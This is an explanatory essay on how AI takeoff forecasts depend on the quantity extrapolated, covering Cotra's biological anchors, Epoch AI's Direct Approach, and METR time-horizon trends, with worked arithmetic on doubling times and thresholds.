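# How the choice of extrapolated quantity shapes AI takeoff forecasts

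## What does an AI takeoff forecast extrapolate?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. A takeoff forecast estimates when this will happen and how long it will take. Forecasters start with something they can measure now, such as the computing power used to train an AI model or AI companies' revenue, and extend the trend until it reaches a level that they believe marks takeoff.

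The resulting dates lie decades apart. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to estimate how much computing power a transformative AI would need. Her median, the year by which she thought such an AI as likely as not, was around 2050, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and its human researchers checked the facts and citations.) In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in the late 2020s. In the same month, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all the work that people now do remotely. He thought most of the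 world would find even that date aggressive, and mentioned the economist William Nordhaus as someone who still allowed for more than a century.

Some of this spread exists only because the forecasts date different events. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, and AI could take over coding or remote work some years before or after that. The forecasters also measured different things. Cotra extended a trend in computing power, Kokotajlo's group has relied on the length of the software tasks that AI can finish, and Erdil relied mostly on the revenue of the chip-maker NVIDIA. Erdil asked, "which trend do we extrapolate?" One hypothesis is that forecasters' different answers to this question account for most of the spread. The rival explanations are the choice of event, the assumptions about whether AI speeds up its own development, and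 the numbers used in otherwise similar calculations.

### Timing and speed

The timing of takeoff is the date when it begins, and its speed is how long it lasts. Writers measure speed in at least two ways. Sarma and colleagues contrast the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with the researcher Paul Christiano, who looked at economic output. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. In Christiano's slow takeoff, economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. That would still be extremely fast growth by historical standards, so a takeoff that Christiano calls slow could well count as moderate for Bostrom. If AI systems improve very fast inside the company that builds them, before anyone else uses them, the takeoff is complete by Bostrom's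 measure while economic output has barely grown.

A forecaster's predicted date is a poor guide to the takeoff speed he or she expects. Erdil predicts a late date but finds it quite plausible that growth will become explosive once AI has automated much of the economy. Other researchers expect superintelligence to arrive a decade or more after AI that can do all AI research, because research has diminishing returns or because hardware and data run short. Sarma and colleagues point out that even dates as early as those in AI 2027 may be compatible with a gradual takeoff.

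### The parts of a forecast

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that published AI 2027, described a simple forecast. Its milestone, the event whose date it predicts, is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. More exactly, the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The extrapolated variable is the measured quantity whose trend the forecaster extends into the future. Here it is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the group extrapolates uplift minus one.

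Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current uplift is 2x, which makes that quantity 1. His threshold, the value at which he takes the milestone to have arrived, is 20x, which makes it 19. He assumes exponential growth with a doubling every five months. For any exponential trend the wait then follows from one line of arithmetic:

*years to milestone = log₂(threshold ÷ current value) × doubling time in years*

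The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the current value to the threshold. Here log₂(19 ÷ 1) is about 4.25, which at five months per doubling takes about 21 months from August 2026. The Automated Coder would therefore arrive around May 2028.

The current value, the threshold and the doubling time are parameters, which a forecaster can change without changing the variable or the structure of the model. The evidence constrains them only loosely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound on current uplift. That figure comes from a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR suspected it was too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, but it recorded employees' own impressions, which may be unreliable. Sarma and colleagues recount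 an earlier METR trial in which developers believed AI had sped them up by 20 percent when they had actually worked 19 percent slower. The formula gives a wait of about 44 months if the current value is 1.04x and 13 months if it is 4x.

A forecast also assumes a curve shape, the form that growth takes. Curve shapes can be sorted by how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. In linear growth, where the variable gains the same amount every year, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling, and if the threshold is above that ceiling, the milestone never comes.

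The shape of the curve can matter a great deal even when everything else is fixed. With Kokotajlo's numbers and a first doubling of five months, the wait is 21 months if growth is exponential and 90 months if it is linear. If growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before, the wait is about 18 months. In that case infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so past a certain point a higher threshold adds hardly any time, and a forecaster who expects such a curve has much less need to know exactly where the threshold lies.

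The calculation so far doesn't include a cause for the growth in coding uplift. A model's structure is the set of causes it includes and the way it connects them. Forecasters argue most about feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project's full model includes this feedback. Its underlying quantity is effective compute, which is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Effective compute grows faster as AI automates more of AI research, and more slowly when growth in chips or in the number of researchers slows. Erdil doubts that the research feedback can go far by itself, since experiments need chips and real-world data as well as ideas. He expects the important feedback to come later, when AI does much of the economy's work and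 companies reinvest the proceeds. Forecasters who use the same trend and threshold can therefore give different dates if their models have different structures.

### What a wrong threshold costs

The threshold is usually the hardest part to defend, because nobody has yet seen the milestone and read off the variable's value at that moment. The formula shows what a mistake costs. If the true threshold is ten times the assumed one, the forecaster has to add log₂(10) doublings to the wait, which is about 3.3. This holds however far away the threshold was to begin with. What the 3.3 doublings amount to in calendar time depends on the variable alone:

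- about 13 months, if the variable doubles every 4 months;
- 3.3 years, if it doubles every year;
- about 78 years, for an economy that grows 3 percent a year and so doubles about every 23 years.

The choice of variable can affect the error in a forecast date more than the care a forecaster takes in estimating its parameters. Suppose one economist spends months estimating the level of world output that would mark transformative AI and gets within a factor of two. At 3 percent annual growth, her date can still be off by 23 years. Another forecaster makes a rough guess about a variable that doubles every four months and misses the right threshold by a factor of ten, but the resulting date is off by only about a year.

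This argument is limited because it compares errors of similar size, while fast variables often have much vaguer thresholds. The AI Futures Project concedes that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. A hundred-thousandfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast by 16.6 doublings, which is five and a half years even at four months per doubling. An error in the doubling time also affects every remaining doubling. If a variable is ten doublings short of its threshold and doubles every eight months instead of the assumed four, it reaches the threshold 40 months later than forecast, three times the delay from the tenfold threshold error. Even a precise date may be for the wrong milestone. This is part of Erdil's objection to short timelines, since he knows of no benchmark that captures the ability to automate remote work.

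### Four families of forecast

The forecasts fall into four families according to the variable they extend.

The oldest of these forecasts extrapolates computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Cotra's version, which estimates how much compute the largest training runs use (about 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020), how fast that amount grows once better algorithms are counted, and how much a transformative AI would need. The forecast date is when the growing amount reaches the amount needed. Several biological comparisons gave very different estimates of that need. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that Cotra divided her probability among them and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. When she posted the draft, Cotra warned that most of her effort had gone into the framework and that the numbers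 were still in flux.

Forecasts in the second family extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), about three months after his previous forecast, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its measurements and tested newer models.

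The third family consists of economic quantities. Some forecasters estimate when gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, will start to grow by about 30 percent a year. Others extrapolate the revenue of AI companies or chip-makers, or the share of national income that goes to workers. Erdil says that extrapolating the labour share would put the automation of remote work a century or more away, while extrapolating NVIDIA's revenue exponentially would put it 7 to 8 years from 2025. He settled on about 20 years because he expected revenue growth to slow.

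The fourth family extrapolates benchmark scores. Single tests soon become too easy, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

| Variable | Milestone | Threshold | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Transformative AI | Compute needed for training, estimated from the human brain and other biological comparisons | About 2050, Cotra's median in 2020 |
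| Time horizon | Automated Coder | A task length that the forecaster has to guess | Mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median in the AI Futures Project's update of early 2026 |
| NVIDIA's revenue, as one of several economic quantities | Full automation of remote work | About $20 trillion a year | About 2045, Erdil's median in 2025 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None built in | None built in | None until a forecaster supplies a threshold from elsewhere |

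The families overlap more than the table suggests. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, then uses its model of effective compute to forecast when that level will be reached. It also treats the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. Steady growth of 15 points a year in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in compute, and the shape of a curve means little without its units. The group also relates revenue to the ECI, estimating that the leading AI company's revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points.

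The choice of variable changes the forecast date only if the variables' thresholds don't correspond or the relationship between the variables changes. If two variables always moved together, and a forecaster converted the threshold correctly from one to the other, both would reach their thresholds on the same day. The AI Futures Project expects the relationship to change somewhat in the case of revenue. It assumes that revenue is currently growing by a factor of 5 to 7 a year, although Anthropic's has grown about tenfold annually for several years, because it thinks a slowdown is near.

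### How to separate the causes of a disagreement

When two forecasts differ by twenty years, the first step is to convert them to the same milestone, because the choice of milestone can change the date greatly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Respondents did not have to extrapolate any particular variable, and the wording of the event alone made a difference of 69 years. Converting a forecast from one milestone to another requires estimating the gap between them, which is itself a small forecast, so some doubt always remains.

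Two forecasts described by Astral Codex Ten both extrapolate effective compute, but their dates differ by 13 years because they use different parameters. In 2023, Tom Davidson added feedback from AI research to Cotra's approach and got a median of 2043. John Crox later reran Davidson's model with growth rates that Epoch AI had measured, chiefly a much higher rate of algorithmic progress, and got 2030.

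Conversely, one can hold the forecaster or the model fixed and change only the variable. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival date of the Automated Coder by extrapolating time horizon, coding uplift and revenue in turn. The three dates were close together, which surprised the group.

These results appear to count against the idea that the variable explains most of the spread, but the last one is weaker evidence than the others suggest. The same few people chose all three thresholds, and they admit that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced them, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. All three variables also fed into the same model of effective compute. The exercise therefore shows only that changing the variable within that model moves the date little. It doesn't cover the approach of Erdil, who starts from revenue and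 expects much weaker feedback.

The wait in a forecast is the number of doublings multiplied by the length of each doubling, so how much each factor contributes to the gap between two forecasts depends on which is changed first. Suppose one forecast has 5 doublings of 5 months (25 months in total) and another has 10 doublings of 12 months (120 months). Raising the first forecast's number of doublings to 10 adds 25 months if its doubling time is still 5 months, but 60 months if its doubling time has already been changed to 12. Each factor's contribution should therefore often be given as a range.

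Comparisons between different people's forecasts are also hard to interpret because people who choose different curves tend to differ on other assumptions too. A forum post, *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, lists the choice of curve as the first of five questions on which AI 2027 and Erdil disagree. The others are whether software can improve itself faster than companies can install hardware, how readily compute turns into economic value, whether automating half of all essential tasks is enough to set off rapid growth, and how much regulation and supply problems slow things down. The post weights the five by one person's judgement, not a model, but it is surely right that the answers depend on one another. Someone who expects the compute trend to continue has more reason to expect self-improving software too. Comparing that person's date with Erdil's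 would therefore attribute the whole gap to the choice of variable, when part of it comes from the expected software feedback.

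## Why did forecasts based on training compute point to about 2050?

Cotra estimated that training a transformative AI in 2020 would have taken far more computing power than any developer could afford. Her date of about 2050 depended on the size of that gap and how fast better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would close it.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, pictured a single machine-learning model that would raise economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 percent a year to 30 percent. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described it as something like GPT-3 with copies at work everywhere. She didn't claim that transformative AI would definitely take this form, but she used the year when such a model would become affordable as a proxy for the year when transformative AI would arrive.

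### How much compute a transformative AI might need

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra turned to the human brain, which at least shows that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has several defensible answers, so she worked out six, which she called biological anchors. She treated each as a hypothesis about how much compute it would take to train the model with 2020 algorithms.

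The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain does while a person grows up. Cotra put this at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied by roughly a thousand, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes.

The evolution anchor counts the computing done in all animal brains since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode worm, and that 10²¹ such ancestors were alive at any one time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, their nervous systems would have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

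For the other four anchors, Cotra used a formula:

*training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points*

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person processes in one second, which for text is three or four words. She assumed 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain. A neural network of the required size, if built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable values, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Existing machine-learning results suggested that the number of data points grows a little more slowly than the number of adjustable values and is about 1,700 × (adjustable values)^0.8.

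Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem: training a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed this would take a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in scale, with 3 billion parameters and using 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. If each data point is an hour of play, or 3,600 subjective seconds, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that no one had done it.

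The hour of play in this example is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research programme might need months. Cotra's three neural-network anchors differ only in effective horizon length, which has a median of 32 seconds for the short horizon, 8.8 hours for the medium and about a year for the long.

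The case for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Evolution produced that ability in animals over generations lasting months or years, and training may need similarly long episodes to select for it. Developers might avoid long episodes by having people reward good behaviour immediately, or by training a model on short steps of reasoning and then chaining the steps together. Some behaviour learned on short tasks might also carry over to long ones.

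Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and her toy model shows why. It assumes that a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what is left goes to the next, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent, but 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

The genome anchor keeps a horizon of years but assumes far fewer adjustable values, equal in number to the 750 million bytes in the human genome, because evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible arrangement of a brain. Cotra found a good argument against this anchor. Mice have a genome of about the same size, so if the anchor were right, a mouse-sized model that learns new games should have cost only a couple of million dollars. Researchers had tried to build such a model and had not succeeded.

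| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing to adulthood, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized set of adjustable values | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
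| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

The medians are the centres of very wide probability distributions, whose low ends Cotra cut off. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. She reasoned that if that were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one or at least made a great deal of money trying. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the other anchors' distributions.

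She chose the weights by judgement. She considered the long-horizon anchor a naive default that erred on the cautious side, and thought it about 80 percent likely that this amount of compute or less would be enough. She could see how someone might put that probability at one third, but not much lower. She gave the last 10 percent to the possibility that even evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

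### When a developer could afford it

At 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion. In Cotra's model, three trends eventually make such a training run affordable. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts, explains that she modelled each trend as an S-shaped curve and multiplied the three together.

The first trend is the price of hardware, which she expected to halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought about a million times as much computing. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her as calling these figures the estimates most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts or interviewed anyone who wrote them.

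The second trend is willingness to spend. Cotra assumed that a training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040, doubling roughly every two years. According to Hadshar, she based the 2040 figure on what a large technology company could raise, which was $50 billion to $100 billion in cash plus loans of up to half its market value of about $1 trillion. Part of that money would go to salaries, data and smaller experiments. She capped spending at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, with the cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme in mind. Once spending reached the cap, it could grow only as fast as GDP, at 3 percent a year.

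The third trend is algorithmic efficiency, which lowers the compute needed for a given result. Researchers had found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because researchers can't yet tune their methods to a transformative task as they can to a narrow test. She also capped the total gain at between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

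One can follow the medium-horizon anchor to a date with these numbers. If a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and the price halved every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. The requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ is 75 million times larger. By 2042 the three trends would have contributed:

- a factor of about 360 from spending, which would have reached some $360 billion, close to the cap;
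- a factor of about 110 from cheaper hardware;
- a factor of about 2,000 from better algorithms, if the requirement has halved every two years since 2020.

The product of these factors is about 80 million, so the model becomes affordable in 2042. If better algorithms halve the compute required every three years, they contribute a factor of only about 160 by then. Spending has almost stopped growing by that point, so the remaining gap takes until 2046 or 2047 to close. S-shaped curves would push both dates back somewhat, because growth slows before it reaches a ceiling.

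The medium-horizon anchor matters so much because of how the anchors are weighted. The three anchors that require less compute have a combined weight of 35 percent, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30 percent brings the total to 50. If the distributions didn't overlap, the median compute requirement for the whole model would be exactly the medium-horizon median. In the full calculation, the chance that a transformative model is affordable is about 8 percent by 2030, just under half by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. It passes 50 percent in 2052, and Epoch AI explains that Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

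The same arithmetic puts the short-horizon anchor in the mid-2030s and the long-horizon anchor in the mid-2050s at the earliest. A forecaster who extrapolates compute and accepts all three of Cotra's trends can therefore still move the date by twenty years or more by changing the assumed horizon. The two anchors differ by a factor of ten million in required compute. Each factor of ten adds about two and a half years while all three trends are running, and about four years once spending reaches its cap.

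In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. Hadshar gives three corrections: the newest chips offered two to three times as much computing per dollar as her reference chip, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together these corrections raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. In the worked example this makes the date two to four years earlier, so cheaper computing explains less than half of her ten-year revision. She had also become a little less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which would make the date later. In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten guessed that her timeline had shortened further.

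### What a forecaster assumes by choosing compute

Forecasters had good reasons to extrapolate compute in 2020. Epoch AI notes that many methods behind modern AI were decades old and began to outperform the alternatives only when researchers had enough computing power to run them. Training compute had grown by a factor of about 10 billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency, by the best-known measure, had improved by a factor of 44 since 2012. Compute also has a natural unit, unlike ideas and data.

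Dating transformative AI by training compute assumes that the capability will follow soon after a developer can pay for the computing. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this assumption could make the dates too early. A developer also needs researchers, experiments and above all some way to let the model practise the important tasks an enormous number of times. It is easy to set up a billion attempts at predicting the next word, but no one knows how to do the same for running a scientific project, even with an unlimited computing budget.

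A forecaster who extrapolates training compute must also set the threshold for transformative AI without measuring what AI systems can do. No number in Cotra's framework represents an AI system's performance on any task, though she did use evidence from machine learning, such as how the need for data grows with the size of a network. She also checked the framework against the present. It implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. If a new model began to do useful research, a forecaster could shift weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short one, but the framework has no rule for how much to shift. The absence of transformative AI so far affects the forecast more directly, because Cotra used it to cut off the low ends of the distributions.

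The assumptions can also make the dates too late. Karnofsky suggests that someone might find a much more efficient way to train AI, or that many specialised systems might together automate science without a single gigantic training run. Earnings from weaker AI could pay for larger models sooner than the spending trend allows. Some of the report's technical reviewers thought Cotra's horizons were too long. Cotra considered the model too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than fifty years out.

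### Does the brain constrain the compute an AI needs?

The best-known criticism of Cotra's report is a 2021 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the compute used by a brain, or by evolution, places no useful constraint on the compute an AI will need, because the AI would use it in an entirely different way. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies two long numbers with a tiny fraction of the computing a person's brain uses for the same task, and nobody could have worked out how much the calculator needs by studying the brain. If this holds for intelligence in general, the required compute depends on which algorithms people discover, and a single discovery could lower it by many orders of magnitude. Cotra's model accounts for better algorithms only by steadily halving the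 required compute every few years, up to a limit on the total reduction.

Yudkowsky also held that the method has a bad record. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander paraphrases him as saying that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another such estimate showing that human-level AI is thirty years away. Yudkowsky himself expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He offered few numbers, though he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, half-seriously.

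Forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes several of them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Moravec's first date was plainly wrong, but Kurzweil's and Legg's are close to what many forecasters now expect. This is only weak support for the method, because around the turn of the century it produced both the late 2020s and 2040, and anyone relying on it would have needed another reason to choose between those dates.

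Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make, both about how people will develop transformative AI and about how closely a forecaster's final view should follow the compute estimates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics raised but still found the method useful, because a crude, expensive way of training AI sets a rough latest date for its arrival. If about 10³⁸ FLOP would probably be enough even with 2020 algorithms, and a developer can afford the equivalent by the 2050s or 2060s, then transformative AI will probably arrive by then, and it may arrive much earlier if someone finds a better method.

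This reply answers Yudkowsky's objection about algorithms, since an unforeseen discovery can only bring the date forward and leaves an upper bound intact. But if the method supplies only a latest date, it is no evidence against AI by 2030, and Cotra's 8 percent for that year does not count as an independent estimate. The 2050 median is then the date when one brute-force route becomes affordable, and someone who expects a faster route can accept the whole calculation and still give a much earlier date. Even the upper bound depends on compute being the main obstacle. If developers can't find a way to let models practise long tasks, transformative AI might not arrive by 2060 even with plenty of affordable computing.

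### Taking the threshold from scaling laws

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which also uses compute as its variable but takes its threshold from neural scaling laws instead of biology. These formulas, fitted to past training runs, relate a language model's compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human writing.

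The idea is to ask how much text a judge would have to read before being able to tell a model's writing from a person's. If a model can produce something as long as a scientific paper and even an ideal judge can't tell the difference, it can presumably do the thinking that goes into such a paper. Loss never falls to zero, because human writing is partly unpredictable. How far a model's loss lies above that minimum is the amount of evidence that each token gives the judge, on average. In outline:

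*tokens the judge needs ≈ evidence the judge requires ÷ (model's loss − lowest possible loss)*

Suppose the judge wants odds of 20 to 1, which takes about 3 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 20). If the model's loss is 0.01 above the minimum, the judge needs about 300 tokens, or roughly a page. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, the length of a paper, the gap has to shrink to 0.0003. The forecaster then uses the scaling law to estimate the compute required. This estimate is an upper bound because a model could be transformative despite quirks of style that an ideal judge would notice, and because real judges would need more text than an ideal one.

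This threshold comes from measurements of AI systems, which answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint, but the forecaster still has to decide how long the text should be. That choice has a large effect on the forecast because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the gap is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, a text ten times as long requires almost 5 million times as much compute, or about 22 doublings. Uncertainty about text length therefore replaces Cotra's uncertainty about horizon length. It is also uncertain whether scaling laws fitted to past models will hold over so many orders of magnitude, and whether imitating finished papers is the same skill as doing the research.

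To estimate a date, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the threshold with investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, much as Cotra did. It gives a probability for each year, which depends on how users set all four components. Epoch AI recommended treating the output as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict. Forecasters who start from compute often add time for obstacles that their models leave out. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gave an overall median of 20 to 30 years until transformative AI, after allowing for model uncertainty and for delays, including expected substantial regulation.

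## Why do forecasts based on task length give earlier dates?

Forecasters who started from computing power had to guess how much a transformative AI would need, without measuring how close existing AI was to it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) offered another variable, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete. Forecasters who extend this trend mostly reach their milestone between 2027 and the early 2030s. Their dates are earlier partly because they usually forecast a narrower event, the automation of coding. The time horizon also doubles every few months, and AI is already within a few doublings of some of the thresholds they propose.

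### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes people. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates. It then gives each AI agent, a model equipped with software tools, six attempts at every task.

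Agents fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In simplified notation:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)*

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since a task of that length gives 1 ÷ 2. The exponent β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 1, and so a 20 percent chance of completing a four-hour task. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, a forecaster who requires 80 percent reliability has to wait for the horizon to double two more times.

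The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI spends working on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI succeeds about half the time overall on tasks as long as its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

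### The trend so far

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

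The first four figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The doubling time is about seven months if the trend line begins in 2019, 131 days if it begins in 2023 and 89 days if it begins in 2024. With the original set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks made the line steeper because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. METR thinks it is now measuring a slightly different quantity.

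In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularization it used for curve fitting (METR, 2026). Regularization is a statistical adjustment that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent, which is only a third of a doubling, or about six weeks if horizons double every four months.

A more serious problem was that the tasks were becoming too easy for AI. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that are much longer and others that are more open-ended.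 Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, or once every four months. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only 24 hours. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between. Still, the trend so far shows little sign of slowing, which counts against the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error made up a large share of computing budgets.

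### From task length to a date

The simplest forecast starts from Opus 4.6's task length of 12 hours in February 2026 and keeps doubling it. The table uses a work-month of 167 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | Date if horizons double every 4 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
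| One work-year | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| 100 work-years | 14.0 | October 2030 | April 2034 |

The earliest and latest dates are 83 months apart. Raising the threshold from a month to 100 years adds 41 months at the faster pace and 72 at the slower one, so the threshold accounts for between half and 86 percent of the range, depending on which input changes first. Noise in the starting point matters less. The dates in the four-month column move ten months earlier if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, the top of its interval, and five months later if it was 5.3 hours.

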